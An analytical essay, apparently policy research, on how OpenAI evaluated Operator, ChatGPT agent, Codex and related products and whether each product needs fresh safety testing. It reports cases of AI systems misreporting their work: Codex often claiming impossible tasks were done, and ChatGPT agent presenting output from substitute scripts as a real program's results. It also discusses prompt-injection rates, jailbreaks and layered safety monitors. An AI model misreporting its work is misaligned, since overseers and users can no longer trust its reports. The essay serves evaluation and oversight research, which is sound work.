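OpenAI compared Operator with GPT-4o and repeated only the tests that Operator's new abilities might affect. The *Operator System Card* (2025) identifies visual browsing as the one new frontier ability. OpenAI thought it could plausibly matter for two tests, one on using biological design tools and suppliers and the other on acquiring resources and self-replication, and adapted both for an agent that controls a computer. Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings of low for cybersecurity and medium for persuasion.

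Operator succeeded in only 1% of attempts at the biology tasks, which earned it a low rating. OpenAI gave details of three tasks:

- Operator reached the upload stage of a DNA order on a supplier's website in 10 of 10 attempts.
- It ran a program that predicts protein structures and reported the right result in 2 of 10.
- It found the right page for a virus's genome every time, but never copied the first 60 letters correctly.

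OpenAI called these three tasks representative, but Operator succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts at them, or 40%. If each task counted equally, an overall success rate of 1% would require about 120 tasks, with Operator failing every attempt at the other 117. Either the three examples were unusually easy or OpenAI calculated the average in some other way.

Many of Operator's failures came from its interface. It read text from screenshots and made mistakes with random-looking strings such as DNA sequences and passwords for online services. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. More detailed instructions raised its success rate at setting up a server from 0% to 90%, but it still failed some of the main autonomy tasks completely.

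The low ratings were therefore reasonable for Operator as OpenAI released it, but they were weak evidence about the risks of the same model with a text browser and a terminal. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent both tools six months later.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with a version of o3, but kept the API version on GPT-4o. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in all three tracked categories. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) applied those ratings to the new version because it had received little extra training and had no direct access to a terminal. OpenAI also checked that the new version did worse than o3 on biological tests, but did not publish the scores.

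This was a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but the argument depended partly on the product not having a terminal. If OpenAI had added one, it could not have reused the argument.

OpenAI did repeat tests of the product's own safeguards. On 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had worked against older versions, the GPT-4o model failed 23% of the time after mitigation and the o3 model 20%. The o3 model also asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%.

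### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and published a full system card the same day. The product had deep research's methods, Operator's visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside data, such as a user's Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had applied that level to biological risk.

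It is not entirely clear what the rating applied to. Fortune (2025) described ChatGPT agent as the first "product" in this class, while Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called it the first "model". In the card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating "this launch" as High.

The test results had not improved much:

| Biological test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of creating a threat | Above 20% at each stage, as was o3 with browsing |
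| 350 unpublished questions on virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models |
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures, open answers | Highest of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, below the expert consensus of 80% |
| Designing new threats with specialists | No significant help beyond existing resources |

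Even the small gains are hard to trace across system cards. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on the test of faulty procedures, just above the median expert. It lowered that score in the ChatGPT agent card after removing more contaminated answers. A reader who compared ChatGPT agent's score with o3's original one could have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse. They found its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but it was weaker at carrying out tasks, such as operating design tools. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. An inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

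OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, as the High threshold requires. It applied the High level anyway because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the new one was slightly better. It reasoned that several increases that each looked minor could together move a model across the threshold.

OpenAI found no comparable reason to raise the other ratings. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on hacking challenges and on tests of AI research. In two simulated networks, neither model could complete an attack without being given partly written attack code. OpenAI focused on hacking results without browsing so that the agent could not look up solutions, but those results did not measure the complete product with its browser.

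### New tools or a newer model?

SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, evaluated ChatGPT agent. Eight of its staff used a version that rarely refused requests. They found it roughly as good as o3 on tasks where finding and combining sources helped little, and better on tasks where it helped a lot.

ChatGPT agent failed on 15 virology questions that o3 also usually got wrong. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. If the agent's chance of answering each question had been 15%, the same as o3's average, it would have got at least four right only about 5% of the time. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 typically failed, which may exaggerate the difference.

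ChatGPT agent also seemed to change during the tests. It had been carrying out a long series of searches and calculations, but it began to answer after one short reasoning step, usually about 15 seconds long. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. This would be good evidence that its earlier advantage came from using tools if nothing but the scaffold had changed. However, a change in the weights could have had the same effect, and each set had only ten questions.

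Some of ChatGPT agent's tools helped it less than one might expect. It could not install or run a protein design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's results. But it designed DNA fragments almost perfectly in another task, and partly succeeded in a task about getting around a control to obtain a pathogen.

Weeks later, OpenAI treated a general-purpose model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI therefore did not consider ChatGPT agent's particular combination of tools necessary for a High rating. But GPT-5 was also a newer model, so its rating does not show how OpenAI would have rated the model behind ChatGPT agent without the tools.

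Most plausibly, the tools supplied much of the improvement over o3, and a small improvement was enough to change the level because the model was already capable. GPT-4o, by contrast, stayed at low in biology even with Operator's browser. A better test would compare the same weights with and without each tool. OpenAI found that browsing helped somewhat on the test of practical knowledge, but reported no such comparison for the terminal or the connectors.

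### What the High rating added

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside assessment, also finds that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. It finds a larger change in OpenAI's argument for release, which for the first time relied on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical advice on biology that could be used for either research or an attack. It then added two monitors to all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, tool use and final answers. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a reasoning model checks whether that content is safe to show.

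In tests with difficult prompts from biologists, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time without the monitors. The classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own difficult test set. If these rates applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, the share of dangerous requests getting through would be

(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

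A good jailbreak might defeat several layers at once, so the true figure could be higher. OpenAI expected an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to detect and ban the account. It also set up a programme to pay researchers who find jailbreaks.

AISI found seven "universal" attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI, another outside tester, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, but considered the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

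OpenAI also asked people without a biology background to answer questions about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. With ChatGPT agent, their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one. Participants used a version with safeguards, so the results apply only to the product with those safeguards in place.

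*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precautionary rating and outside testing as an example for other developers.

### Where ChatGPT agent did worse than Operator

The new product was not safer in every respect. OpenAI compared it with both versions of Operator on tests of agent behaviour:

| Share of cases handled safely | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
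|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data and then leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on three of the four tests, and it had access to more private data through its connectors. These tests covered only the model's behaviour, so OpenAI relied on other parts of the product to reduce the danger. It disabled ChatGPT's memory, which an attacker might otherwise have extracted, and limited what the terminal could download. The agent also paused on sensitive websites, such as a bank's, if the user stopped watching.

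OpenAI found these problems because it also tested the agent as a product. A High rating in biology would not have revealed any of them.

### Codex and the growing addenda

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Its first version, in May 2025, used codex-1, which OpenAI made by training o3 further on real coding tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) relied on the company's assessment of o3, arguing that the extra training mainly affected coding style and safety. As support, it cited codex-1's performance on SWE-bench, which was similar to o3's. The Safety Advisory Group placed codex-1 below High in every category.

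A similar score on software problems is reasonable evidence about AI self-improvement, weaker evidence about hacking, and almost no evidence about biology. Applying o3's biology rating to the model depended on the plausible assumption that training on code would not teach it much about pathogens.

OpenAI tested risks specific to Codex. It found that the agent often reported completing tasks that were impossible. After further training, the agent correctly reported failure in 85% of cases, up from 15%. OpenAI also cut off the agent's internet access while it worked, which protected against online attacks and malicious web pages.

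By September, users could let Codex visit websites of their choice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covers that option and a new model, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI reported that the model improved significantly on hacking tests but again concluded that it was below High in cybersecurity. It gave no test scores, so readers could not tell how far below. For biology, OpenAI applied GPT-5's High rating and safeguards to the new model.

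OpenAI published separate biology and cybersecurity results for its next major Codex models. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) includes a kind of threshold that the company usually keeps private. For a test of correcting unpublished laboratory procedures, OpenAI used an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert's score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

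The repeated test with long questions about biological threats was uninformative because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt. This mattered little for the rating because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* reported that GPT-5.2-Codex was the company's best model yet on professional hacking challenges, and attributed this partly to compaction. Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

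The word "addendum" does not reliably indicate how much testing OpenAI did. The first Codex addendum relied mainly on another model's evaluation, while the December one included a substantial evaluation of its own.

### GPT-4.1 and Atlas

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. That explanation did not establish whether OpenAI had run capability tests.

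CyberScoop reported an objection from Jurinčić, whose team at the security company SplxAI had tested GPT-4.1. He saw less difference than OpenAI did between testing frontier models and testing fine-tuned ones. He expected many companies to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's marketing compared it with OpenAI's most popular business model. His team needed four to five hours to write effective security instructions for the new model, and he thought less specialized companies would probably reuse their old instructions.

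His objection is a good reason to publish information about ordinary security, which can get worse even when a model isn't more capable, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 came near a threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm much better than ordinary security.

Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, raised similar questions. OpenAI announced it on 21 October 2025 in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* and has since deprecated it. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reported that the browser's agent could complete tasks on websites by itself, and that security researchers doubted its defences against prompt injection.

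Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that users could also let ChatGPT remember details from their browsing. OpenAI had disabled memory in ChatGPT agent three months earlier because of prompt injection. Atlas and ChatGPT agent could both act on websites, but OpenAI could not assume that tests of the agent covered an attack aimed at browsing memories.

### The releases compared

In the table, "inherited" means that OpenAI relied on an earlier model's rating. "None published" means that OpenAI published no results, but it may still have run tests, as the delay in publishing deep research's results showed.

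In every case where OpenAI is known to have repeated capability tests, it had changed the model's weights. There is therefore no clear example among these releases of OpenAI retesting an unchanged model because a product gave it new tools.

| Product or model | Underlying model | Did the weights change? | What OpenAI published | Were capability tests repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | GPT-4o | Yes | System card, 23 January 2025 | Two adapted tests; other ratings inherited |
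| Deep research | Early o3 | Yes | System card, 25 February 2025 | Yes, in all four categories |
| GPT-4.1 | Itself | Yes, a new model | No system card at its April 2025 release | None published |
| Codex with codex-1 | o3 | Yes | Addendum, 16 May 2025 | SWE-bench comparison; otherwise relied on o3's assessment |
| Operator with o3 | o3 | Yes, with little extra training | Addendum, 23 May 2025 | Biology, without scores; other ratings inherited |
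| ChatGPT agent | Same family as o3 | Yes | System card, 17 July 2025 | Yes, in all three categories |
| Codex with GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | Yes | Addendum, 15 September 2025 | Cybersecurity, without scores; biology rating inherited |
| Atlas | ChatGPT's models | Unclear | Announcement, 21 October 2025 | Unclear |
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Updated reasoning model | Yes | System card, 18 November 2025 | Yes, including biology and cybersecurity |
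| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Yes | Addendum, 18 December 2025 | Yes, including biology and cybersecurity |

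## Should a product built on an evaluated model be evaluated again?

A developer could answer this question in four ways. It could test the model once, as thoroughly as possible, and apply the result to every product. It could evaluate each product separately, or evaluate only those that meet a stated condition. Or it could test the model's capabilities once and test the safeguards before every deployment.

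### One thorough test of the model

Suppose testers remove a model's refusals, give it the best tools they can find and let it run for a long time. A typical product uses the same weights with weaker tools, tighter limits and working safeguards. If the testers couldn't get dangerous help from the model, someone using the product probably can't either. Another round of tests would take up experts' time, and the developer would learn little from it.

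OpenAI and Google DeepMind both test with strong scaffolds partly for this reason, although neither treats one result as final. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, supports this approach, rating arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities as potentially strong if the developer can show a large margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. The margin is needed because better scaffolds may appear after the test. The guide also predicts that such arguments will eventually fail, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

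*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single test is only as good as its scaffold. Developers also have a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a company gains nothing by building the most powerful hacking system it can from its own model, because if the system works, the company has to admit that it is knowingly releasing something attackers can use. OpenAI has since rated its own models High and Critical in cybersecurity, so this incentive doesn't always keep developers from reporting dangerous capabilities, but it is a reason to have outsiders do some of the elicitation.

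### How far does a safety margin stretch?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 40% on a proxy test for biological risk, and the developer's indicative threshold is 60%. The margin is therefore

60 − 40 = 20 percentage points

The testers used the best scaffold they had, so most products would score 40% or less. A product scores higher only if it has something the testers lacked. Here are four such products:

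| What the product adds | Gain | Score | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better search tool | 5 points | 45% | Yes |
| Longer runs | 4 points | 44% | Yes |
| A library of expert laboratory protocols | 12 points | 52% | Yes |
| The library and longer runs together | 23 points | 63% | No |

The original test covers the first three products, in the sense that none reaches the threshold, but the developer would have to investigate the last one further.

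The last product gains more than the sum of the gains from each addition because the model can use the extra time well only when it has the protocols. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found this kind of interaction in real agents. They gave coding agents four tasks in astronomy and genomics. In each, the agent had to find and judge a specialist scientific model, and usually run it. They varied the information the agent received, its time limit, the size of its underlying model and two other settings, for 432 combinations per task. Information had the largest effect, and extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A developer that measures each new feature separately could therefore miss a jump in capability when it combines them.

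The true margin may be even smaller because test scores vary by chance. If the proxy test had 100 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 40% would be roughly 30% to 50%. The true margin could then be only 10 points, and the protocol library alone might raise the score by that much. Agents also often do better or worse when they repeat a task. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54% of the variation in their scores to repeating the same configuration, so one run per task would be a poor basis for a safety margin.

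The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows at the time of the test how good later scaffolds will be. If new scaffolds added 1.5 points a month, the 20-point margin would last about 13 months. At 4 points a month, it would last five. Models can stay in use for that long, as the o3 version of deep research did in OpenAI's API. A single test therefore supports a claim about today's products much better than a claim about every product built on the model later.

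Past gains would not have been easy to predict. Davidson and colleagues describe WebGPT, an early project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a web browser and choose among several answers. On a test of truthfulness, a small version of GPT-3 improved more from these changes than from a 220-fold increase in training compute. The extra training used a tiny fraction of the original training compute. For some scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues couldn't calculate a gain because the plain model couldn't attempt the task. One example is a GPT-4 agent that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. Evaluators can learn little about that kind of ability from a margin measured with questions and answers.

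A developer can at least explain how it chose its margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for mentioning a "safety buffer" in its framework without explaining how it forecast later improvements or which ones the buffer allows for. The paper adds that reasoning models make the problem worse, because anyone can improve them by paying for more computing time.

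But if the margin is outdated, the developer could retest the model with the best new scaffold instead of testing every product. The result would again cover all the weaker products built on the model.

### Testing the system that people use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, with a few exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a malicious website. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The model writing it has no access to the website, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

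*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on frontier models with the assessment of self-driving cars, where engineers consider the road layout, speed limits and weather in which a car will operate. By the same reasoning, a research agent with access to a company's email needs a different assessment from one that reads only public websites.

The best experimental support comes from tests of whether a refusal in chat still holds when a model can act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They put each request to a model once in plain chat and again with tools it could call, such as one for retrieving a patient's record. Simple programs then checked whether the model had taken a forbidden action, for example by requesting protected data or skipping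 an approval. Among the requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe action ranged from 10% to 52%:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of these that led to an unsafe action with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R looks safest partly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models much more than others. Gemma's rate fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3%, while Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

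The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tools, because Gupta and colleagues also reworded the requests to mention them. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tools changed models' safety even when the prompts and policies stayed the same, though it tested only one simulated setting. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) suggests a mechanism. The scaffold inserts a technical description of each tool into the model's input, and this description shifts the internal activity associated with refusing. When the experimenters counteracted that shift, the model refused more often.

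These models are smaller than the ones that preparedness frameworks mainly concern. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) covers two stronger ones, GPT-4o and GPT-5. As agents without an explicit safety step, they refused none of the harmful tasks. With a scaffold that made them consider safety and gave them the option to refuse, they refused more than 90%, and GPT-5 still completed 99% of harmless tasks. The first result is partly due to the set-up, which gave the agents no dedicated way to refuse. It matters here because a developer could build a product with the same omission.

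Larger experiments give a more mixed picture. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports more than 60,000 scored tests of six leading models for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two common scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. A third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently in part because it dropped the multiple-choice options. The effect also varied by model. On sycophancy, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration. Someone who favours fewer tests could reply that two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average score, and that none of these benchmarks concerns severe harm.

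Nearly all this evidence is about how a model behaves rather than how much it knows. It supports testing whether a product still refuses dangerous requests, but it gives little reason to repeat a set of virology questions each time a developer makes a small change to the interface.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask for that either. They want defences mainly at the points where attacks arrive, such as email scanners, and they want outside testers to study what attackers can do that they couldn't before. Their phishing example shows a limit of product evaluations, because the developer of an email assistant has no more access to the criminal's website than the model does.

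Product tests can also come too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to treating advanced AI like an ordinary product. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates one reason for concern, since it came from an internal test rather than a product.

### Waiting for a trigger

Most changes to a product, such as a new font, don't affect severe risks like someone making a pathogen, and evaluating them leaves a team less time for dangerous changes. OpenAI's framework and the European code therefore rely largely on triggers, which are conditions that call for a new evaluation. With triggers, a company can also decide what counts as a warning sign before it has a launch date to meet.

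In the invented example, the developer could run a short automated test on each new product and order a full evaluation if the score rose by more than 10 points, half the margin. The better search tool would pass, while the protocol library would need a full evaluation even though its score stayed below the threshold. Like Google DeepMind, the developer would measure each gain since the last full evaluation.

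A capability score alone isn't enough to identify risks that come from what a product can access. Connecting an agent to a user's inbox might not raise its biology score, but it would give attackers a new way to reach the agent and something worth stealing. The developer would also need to evaluate the product again when it gains new data sources or can take new kinds of action.

Any list can miss important items because someone has to think of them first. A list of features such as browsers and terminals, for example, would omit the settings behind Astra's large gain on puzzle games. A quick test can catch such a change only if the developer runs it even when nothing on the list has happened.

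### Capabilities once, safeguards every time

The remaining approach divides the tests between the model and the product. The developer tests once, with strong tools, for capabilities that come mostly from the model, such as knowledge of virology. Before each deployment, the developer tests the features that depend mostly on the product, such as monitoring, permissions and defences against malicious web pages.

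O'Keefe (2024) comes close to this view in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that ruling out either kind in general is unhelpful. He was writing about where to intervene, but the same reasoning applies to tests.

OpenAI's rules already separate capabilities from safeguards, with a report on each: a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. In its November account, OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage and asks whether the combined protections suit a model's capabilities and access. This needn't be slow, because a company can often reuse protections. OpenAI's framework expects that most deployments may need "few new safeguards" and little new testing of them.

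That expectation is reasonable for a filter that checks every message the same way. It is riskier for refusals, given what Gupta and colleagues found. A developer that reuses a safeguard should at least check that it works on the new product's tool calls as well as its text. OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT agent handled private data show the benefit of checking.

Dividing the work makes even more sense once a model has reached the top level. Astra is already rated Critical in cybersecurity, so no product could raise that rating. More capability tests might still help OpenAI decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but it matters more whether those safeguards hold in each place where people use the model.

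The division is less clear for tools that complete a dangerous task. A developer that connects a model to laboratory equipment, for example, changes both what the system can do and which safeguards it needs. Testing capability only once also has the weakness described in the margin example, which the developer can avoid by repeating the test as scaffolds improve.

### How the approaches work in practice

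The table compares the four approaches on the practical problems that a developer is likely to face:

| Problem | One test per model | Every product | Triggers | Capabilities once, safeguards every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and delay | Lowest | Highest | Depends on how many changes qualify | Moderate |
| Frequent releases | Easy, until the result is out of date | Risks long delays or superficial tests | Manageable if screening is quick | Manageable if the safeguard tests are largely automatic |
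| Products made by outsiders | Works if the testers anticipated the outsiders' tools | Most outsiders can't test for CBRN risk | Outsiders may not notice or report a trigger | The model's developer tests for CBRN risk, and outsiders test their own safeguards |
| Tools invented after the first test | Weak | Good for new products, but misses the effect on older ones | Good if the trigger covers the tool | Weak unless the developer retests the model |
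| Prompt injection and other risks found in use | Misses most of them | Good | Good if new data sources and actions count | Good |

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the workload could differ. A developer releases 4 models and 30 products a year. A capability evaluation takes a team three weeks, and a safeguard test takes one.

- Testing only the models takes 4 × 3 = 12 team-weeks.
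- Adding both kinds of test for every product takes 12 + 30 × 4 = 132.
- If one product in five meets a trigger and then gets both kinds of test, the total is 12 + 6 × 4 = 36.
- Testing capabilities once per model and safeguards for every product takes 12 + 30 × 1 = 42.

On these assumptions, using triggers takes fewer resources than testing every product's safeguards only if fewer than a quarter of the products meet a trigger. It also leaves the other products' safeguards untested.

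Safety evaluations already face time pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI now says its stricter requirements slow its releases. If a rule required experts to spend weeks on every small product, the company would probably either release much less often or make the evaluations superficial.

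Evaluating every product is hardest when outside companies build them. To test its research agent for CBRN risk, a start-up would need biologists, private test questions and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Giving thousands of customers that version would create the danger that the evaluation is supposed to prevent. The model's developer is better placed to run these tests, but it may not know what the start-up has built. In doubtful cases, the start-up could give the developer its scaffold to test. The start-up could check for prompt injection itself, since that requires no secret knowledge about weapons.

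### What would settle the disagreement?

People who favour a single test and those who favour many disagree partly about how well elicitation predicts what later products can do. Developers could measure this by keeping the weights of each evaluated model and repeating the original tests every six months with the best scaffolds then available. If the scores rarely rose by more than the original margin, one thorough test would be enough for most products. If they often did, ratings would need to expire. The tests would have to include biology and hacking, not just puzzle games and ordinary programming. It would also help if developers wrote down in advance how large a gain they expected.

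Another disagreement is about whether safeguards carry over from one product to the next. A developer could test this by sending the same harmful requests through its chatbot, its agents and its API, with all the usual monitoring switched on. This would extend the method of Gupta and colleagues to frontier models and real products. The scoring would have to stay the same throughout, since Gringras found that changing multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, which also required a change in scoring, could move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. The testers should also count attempts that an outside filter stopped. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* warns that a filter can prevent visible harm while the model keeps trying to break the rules, and such a model would be dangerous in a product without that filter.

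Hardy and colleagues recommend that evaluators first decide whether they want to measure a model or a complete system. Some of the dispute would disappear if developers did this, because a company that says "we tested the model" and a critic who replies "you didn't test the product" may both be right.

The last disagreement is over who should decide whether a change is significant. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which decides unclear cases, knows the unpublished thresholds and can act quickly, but its members work for a company that wants to release the product. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside reviews of how the company evaluates and interprets risk, so the company could ask reviewers to examine these decisions too.

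One useful experiment would be to give outside reviewers the files the group received on past product changes, without revealing its decisions. If the reviewers mostly agreed with the group, there would be less reason to take the decision away from it. If they often disagreed, OpenAI could test some of the disputed products to find out who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour outside testers but warn that these testers can also be biased, noting that groups funded by a few organizations had produced much of the early evidence on AI and biological risk. Even good evidence about each side's accuracy wouldn't fully settle who should decide, because a wrong decision could harm people who had no say in choosing either the company's experts or the outside ones.
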